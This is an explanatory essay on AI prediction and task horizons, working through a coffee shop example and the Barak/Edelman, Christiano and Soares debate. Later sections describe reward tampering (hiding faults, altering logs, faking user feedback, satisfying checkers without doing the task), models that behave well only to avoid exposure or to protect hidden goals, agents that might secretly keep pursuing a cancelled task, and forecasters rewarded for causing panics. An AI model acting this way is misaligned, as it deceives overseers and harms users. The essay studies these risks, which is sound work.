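A planner needs to predict the effects of a decision only until it can detect and reverse a mistake. If it will find out tomorrow that today's decision was wrong, and can then reverse it, a forecast for tomorrow is enough. Slow growth in the prediction horizon therefore matters a great deal for plans whose mistakes are discovered late or can't be reversed, and hardly at all for plans that can be corrected quickly.

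### Fixed plans and replanning

Suppose the coffee shop also sells about 200 fresh cakes a week and throws away any left over. Each week's demand, including customers who find the shelf empty, equals the previous week's demand plus a random change with a standard deviation of 10 cakes. The owner's best forecast for any future week is then the latest week's demand. The standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the square root of the number of weeks ahead, from 10 cakes at one week to 50 at 25 weeks.

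She could fix all 25 weekly orders at the start, or she could order afresh every week. An order misses demand by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, which gives these totals:

| How she orders | Cakes too many or too few over 25 weeks |
|---|---|
| Every week, for delivery one week later | 200 |
| Every week, for delivery four weeks later | 380 |
| Every week, for delivery 16 weeks later | 640 |
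| All at the start | 680 |

With fast delivery, weekly ordering cuts her mistakes by about 70%. Her forecasts are no better than before, but she never has to rely on one for more than a week ahead. When delivery takes 16 weeks, she still revises her order every week but gains almost nothing, because each revision takes effect so late. A delay in learning the results of a decision does the same damage. If she switches to a cheaper recipe and customers take four months to leave, her weekly sales will look fine for most of that time.

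An irreversible step is like a very long delay. If she buys an oven that will last two years, its size has to suit demand about 100 weeks from now, and her forecast for that far ahead has a standard deviation of 100 cakes. If the oven is the wrong size, she will see this from her weekly sales but won't be able to change it. She could instead rent one for three months at a time, paying more so that she doesn't have to forecast two years ahead.

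Opponents who adapt cause a different problem. Suppose demand is otherwise steady at 200 cakes a week, and a rival notices that she always orders the number customers wanted the week before. He holds a half-price sale every second week, so demand at her shop alternates between 150 and 250. Her order is then wrong by 100 cakes every week. If she had ignored last week's demand and always ordered 200, she would have been wrong by only 50. A longer prediction horizon wouldn't help, since she is only trying to predict next week. She needs to predict what her rival will do based on his predictions of her orders. Language models are still poor at this, as Ni and colleagues found when models had to guess the other players' orders in Diplomacy.

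A fixed plan could in principle contain an instruction for every contingency, but if demand can rise, fall or stay the same each week, there are about 847 billion possible histories over 25 weeks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, argues that most serious projects have too many contingencies to list. Nobody can write out in advance how a biologist should respond to every possible result of every experiment. The instruction "look at the result and think again" is far shorter, but a plan that uses it has to include something that thinks.

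### Coarse forecasts for distant results

An owner who replans every week still needs some idea of where she is going. Chess programs handle this by searching a limited number of moves ahead and then giving the resulting position a score, which stands in for the rest of the game. A planner can do the same:

value of an action = predicted result in the short run + estimated worth of the situation it leads to

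Suppose a price cut would lose the shop $400 this month but bring in 30 new regular customers. The cut gains 30 × $20 − $400 = $200 if each new regular brings in $20 of profit over the next two years, but loses $100 if each brings in only $10. To decide, the owner only needs to know whether a regular will bring in more than about $13, not who will come in on which day next year. A forecast with so little detail can stay useful much further ahead than a forecast of weekly sales.

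But an error in the estimated value of a regular customer is also harder to notice. Weekly orders can be too large or too small, and these mistakes show up within days, whereas an owner who overestimates what a regular customer is worth will make the same mistake every month until the two years are over.

Barak and Edelman similarly think that the intuition of successful chief executives is often more about how much weight to give different measures, such as market share and short-term profit, than about any particular decision. The $20 is a weight of this kind. In the discussion that followed their essay, Barak gave the example of a self-driving car travelling from New York to Los Angeles. He expects it to divide the journey into many short drives, and doesn't expect anyone to train it by rewarding it only if it reaches Los Angeles.

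Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said in the same discussion that he thinks most long-range planning consists of short pieces of thinking about distant questions. If so, a longer task time horizon could improve long-range plans even if the prediction horizon stays the same, because a model that can work for a week can compare more options and check more of its reasoning. Christiano was less sure that this applies to forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which may take sustained effort that can't be divided as easily into short pieces.

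### A chief executive with AI advisers

In November 2022, Barak and Edelman imagined two competing firms. One has a human chief executive, with AI systems as engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They chose this comparison because people competing with an AI planner would have AI tools of their own.

An adviser in their sense simulates the effects of each decision and explains its advice in terms the executive can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. An AI chief executive would improve on such an adviser only if it found strategies that have no explanation of this kind. In chess, the only justification for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. A firm that followed a strategy like this would have to trust it without seeing measurable progress along the way, and would lose the benefit if it gave up halfway.

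Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable for plans that depend on long chains of exact countermoves. They conclude that AI's main advantage will be in work that people can judge soon after it is done, such as designing software or bridges. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test a design's strength before building it. An AI engineer might easily outperform a human engineer without AI tools, while an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one.

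The conclusion depends less on the prediction horizon than it appears to. A better forecast of next year's coffee prices would help both firms, since the human executive could get it from an adviser. The AI-run firm gains an advantage only from forecasts and plans that the human can't understand, can't check or can't use in time. Barak and Edelman think people can check a great deal, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, physicists needed centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but they can teach it to undergraduates.

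One commenter still doubted that the human executive could keep up. Jeff Bezos might read a thousand pages of reports a day, while an AI system running Amazon could, by the commenter's rough estimate, take in about 30 million times as much, including the behaviour of individual customers. An executive who reads only a few pages of summary from AI advisers will miss patterns that can be found only by seeing all the data. If the advisers instead find those patterns and choose the strategy themselves, the human has nothing left to decide, and the advisers together are in effect an AI chief executive.

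A successful partnership between people and AI may not last. Barak and Edelman mention the example of chess in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program could consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. People may remain useful for longer in business, which has hidden events and changing rules that chess lacks.

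Small advantages in foresight can also decide a competition. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an army that can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy, or a trader who is slightly better at predicting prices, may win everything at stake. Suppose two firms compete in many equally important contests, such as bids for customers, and the better forecaster has a 55% chance of winning each one. It will win most of 101 contests 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 contests 99.9% of the time. This argument requires many contests with quick results, but only a slightly better short-range forecast in each. It therefore fits Barak and Edelman's view of where AI is strongest, but undermines their view that this strength won't add up to a long-term advantage.

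Speed matters for the same reason. In the cake example, reacting after one week instead of four was worth about as much as halving every forecasting error. A firm that acts on news within minutes needs less foresight than one whose chief executive has to read a report first. Copies of one system can also study many options at once. Vanessa Kosoy adds that human organisations grow less efficiently because people exchange information slowly and don't fully trust each other. Barak replied that short-term AI would help people with everything that takes memory and speed. That would help them analyse the news faster, but waiting for a person to approve a decision would still cause a delay.

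Kosoy's other objection is that many short-term goals are hard to specify. If people use short-term AI to defend themselves against a hostile AI system, they have to tell their own AI what counts as an attack. Barak thought hacking was a poor example of this difficulty, because experts already catalogue and score security flaws, and anyone can run attack code to see whether it works. Kosoy agreed about the example but not the conclusion. A proof that software is secure fails if the attacker exploits a hardware flaw that the proof ignored, and nobody knows how to write such a proof for protection against biological weapons.

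Barak himself described how a short-term goal can go wrong even when developers can measure it. OpenAI had trained a model to imitate people's ratings of GPT-3's answers, then trained GPT-3 to score well on that model. At first people liked the answers more as the score rose, but with too much training their ratings fell while the score kept rising. He concluded that developers should use concrete measures, such as how fast a web page loads, rather than a learned imitation of human judgement. But a shop owner who wants loyal customers has no measure that simple, and she may not find out for months whether the one she chose was any good.

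Since 2022, AI agents have improved fastest at programming and other work that can be checked quickly, as Barak and Edelman expected. Nobody has yet run their contest between two firms. The result would depend mostly on how many decisions a business can turn into short, checkable tasks, and on how much time it loses by having a person approve those decisions.

### Short-term training and long-term goals

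Barak and Edelman wanted to know who would win because many people fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own will escape human control. If systems with only short-term goals are about as useful, developers can build those instead. Barak and Edelman say a system has a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. This definition lets them ask whether training on short-term results would produce long-term goals.

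They argue that it need not, because training strengthens only what improves the training score. A long-term goal would emerge reliably only if it were linked to that score. They illustrate this with a language model that writes nothing but the word "blah". The first few repetitions are very improbable, but after about ten, a reader would expect another. Suppose the training penalty averages 3 points per token for ordinary text, but is 10 points for each of the first ten blahs and 0.01 for each one after that. Over 1,000 tokens, the total penalty would be 3,000 points for ordinary text and about 110 for the blahs. A model that planned ahead to minimise its total penalty would therefore write "blah".

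During training, GPT-3 could not make later tokens easier to predict by its choice of earlier ones, because each prediction was scored on text that people had written. In the same way, Barak and Edelman say, a system that learns to pass one software test at a time has no reason to write a faulty test now to get easy rewards later.

They also expect a system to learn much less after training than during it. They compare the roughly 2 million tokens a worker reads and hears in a year with a trillion tokens of training text. They equate the trillion tokens with 5 million years of work, but a trillion divided by 2 million is 500,000.

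This argument depends on how many steps, or how much calendar time, a single reward covers during training. It was stronger in 2022, when models were trained mostly by next-token prediction, than it is for agents that learn from rewards at the end of long tasks. Such an agent has a reason to accept a loss early in a task for a gain later. But a reward for a task that takes hours still doesn't favour plans whose benefits come years later.

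Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its main advantage in short, well-defined work, but he worried about what developers would do when their short-term measures failed. A company training a model to write code for its website, for example, can ask people to read the code and judge the model's reasons for it, or it can run the code and reward good results in the first hour. Running the code is usually the better test, so competition pushes companies towards it. But rewarding early results also rewards code that hides faults, alters the logs or fakes complaints and praise from users. METR's agents have already done a simple version of this by satisfying the checking program without doing the task.

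The company may discover the tampering weeks later and train the model against it. The model could then learn to stop tampering, or only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within weeks. In the second case, its behaviour would serve a goal that extends over weeks, although the company only wanted good code today. If the company keeps discovering tampering late and training against it, that period could grow to months or years.

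Some invented numbers show how selection could do this. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Ninety tamper whenever it benefits them in the short run, five are honest, and five behave well for now because exposure would harm their long-term goals. Each audit catches 80% of the remaining tamperers, which the developer discards. After three audits, fewer than one of the ninety remains on average, so nearly half of the surviving models have long-term goals that exposure would harm. The audits have removed almost all the visible misbehaviour, but they haven't separated the honest models from those behaving well for now.

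In what he called a wild guess, Christiano gave a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. Edelman objected that this would require companies to ignore a danger they knew about. He compared a misaligned AI system to a dishonest employee, whose employer suffers much of the harm and has good reason to investigate. Another commenter replied that the easiest response to each incident would be to train away the visible symptom, much as doctors overuse antibiotics because each prescription seems sensible on its own.

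Edelman's comparison is most convincing when tampering quickly costs the company money, and the reply to it is most convincing when tampering stays hidden. The important horizon for oversight is therefore the longest delay after which developers still discover a problem and train against it.

Long-term goals might also arise without any late corrections. If a model acquires a distant goal by chance during training and understands that bad scores will lead to that goal being changed, it can protect the goal by scoring well. Christiano points out that a great many distant goals would therefore produce good scores, but only a narrow range of short-term goals would, such as aiming for the score itself. Developers couldn't tell from a model's behaviour in training which of these goals it had. He gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple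 solutions.

Edelman found the scenario plausible but speculative, and suggested that training might work against it. A model that aims directly at the task can improve with every example, while one with a distant goal learns less efficiently because it has to work out each time that doing the task well serves that goal. He also argued that people would lose control only if the scenario occurred very consistently. Christiano agreed that occasional cases would be much less dangerous, but noted that developers might not be able to tell which of their models were affected.

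Neither of Christiano's scenarios requires a model to be better than people at long-range planning. A model with a short prediction horizon can still have a long-term goal, just as a person who can't foresee the stock market can save for retirement. Barak argued that training needs billions of scored examples, which favours objectives that developers can score quickly. Christiano accepted that this would make models slower to learn complex long-range skills. But he noted that next-token prediction already teaches models a lot about how slow processes work, so a little further training could direct that knowledge towards distant goals.

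Training a model with short-term rewards is not enough to keep a system's goals short-term, because a scaffold can supply a long-term goal later. One commenter described a system that writes the best long-term plan it can for a company's profits, carries out the first step, and then starts again. Each of these tasks is short, and a developer could train a model to do it with short-term rewards, but the whole system behaves as if it had a long-term goal. Edelman said he would class it as closer to a long-term system.

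### Long tasks and wanting things

Soares goes further and argues that two observations about the language models of the time are more or less the same fact: they didn't seem to want anything, and they did badly at long tasks, such as new large-scale engineering projects. He was replying to people who thought the first observation should change the minds of researchers worried about AI agents. By "wanting" he means only that a system's behaviour keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets, whether or not the system feels anything.

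His argument starts from how large a complete plan would have to be. Long projects involve surprises that nobody could have listed in advance, so a system can finish one only by noticing each surprise and finding another way to the same result. By his definition, a system that does this wants the result. He says it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for AI systems to succeed at long tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

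Christiano thinks this uses the word "wanting" for two different things. If a model suggests good ways around every obstacle when a person asks how to get X, and helps just as well when the person asks how to get Y, the person still controls the target. The usual arguments about dangerous AI concern systems whose targets people can't change or even discover. Christiano also says that progress on long tasks should already count as evidence. AI systems had been getting better at them without obvious signs of wanting in this stronger sense, and he asked Soares to name a task that would be impossible without it.

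Another participant suggested how a system could complete a six-month project without wanting its result. A person would rate how useful each hour of the system's work seemed for the project. The system would learn to take actions that look useful to the rater, rather than to bring about the result by any means. This may make it less capable, since a person will underrate a good move whose purpose isn't obvious. Companies work somewhat like this, because they achieve things over decades with employees who mostly care about this year's review. A critic answered that the employees do want something, which is to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own.

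Someone who largely agreed with Soares proposed treating wanting as a matter of degree. On this view, a language model already wants things to some extent when a scaffold keeps it working towards a goal, and whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. This seems the most useful way to divide the problem. Today's agents can complete much longer tasks than the chatbots Soares was writing about, so by his definition they must want things more.

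That rise in the task time horizon doesn't settle Christiano's question. A tester could investigate it by giving an agent a long task, putting obstacles in its way, and then cancelling the task or replacing it with the opposite one. If the agent overcomes the obstacles but drops the task when told to, it has wants only in Soares's sense. If it keeps working towards the old target, openly or secretly, it has the kind of wants that Christiano worries about. However, a cautious agent might drop the task only because it suspects a test.

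### Using models as predictors

If agents are risky, people could make the choices themselves and use models only to predict the results of actions. This is the purest form of Barak and Edelman's AI adviser. It depends mainly on the model's prediction horizon and on causal forecasts, since the user needs to know what each action would change. A long task time horizon is less important because the model doesn't carry out any actions.

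Soares doubts that this would work for ambitious projects. A predictor asked for a complete plan may find none or run out of time. If it finds one, the plan will probably include running a system that thinks as events unfold. The user can instead report each new event and ask only for the next action, but may be unable to understand what that action is for. A user who carries out a long series of such actions is carrying out an agent's plan, even if the software is called a predictor. The proposal is much better suited to decisions with a few clear options, such as whether to sign a lease, than to running a company.

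Predictors also have a problem when people can read their forecasts before the outcome, because a forecast can then change the chance of the event it predicts. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster can't change that chance.

Suppose a model publishes the chance that a bank will fail. A forecast of 5% keeps customers calm, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. A forecast of 99% makes them rush to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so their expected squared error is q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of failure. That is 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. Lower is better, so training on this score would reward the model for starting the panic. The danger grows with the prediction horizon, because a forecast about next year has much longer to influence events than one about tonight.

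Training on past events avoids this incentive, since a forecast made today can't affect what happened last year. The incentive comes back if developers train on live questions and publish the forecasts. They could keep the forecasts secret until the outcome is known, but the model would then learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecasts. That is of limited use to people who do read them, because they may act on a forecast and change the outcome.

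Many forecasts also stop being accurate once someone acts on them. If the coffee shop's owner learns from a model that she has a 60% chance of going out of business this year, she will change her plans, and the figure will no longer apply. A forecast for someone who will act on it has to specify the action it assumes, for example a 60% chance of closing if she keeps her present prices and 35% if she stops selling cakes.
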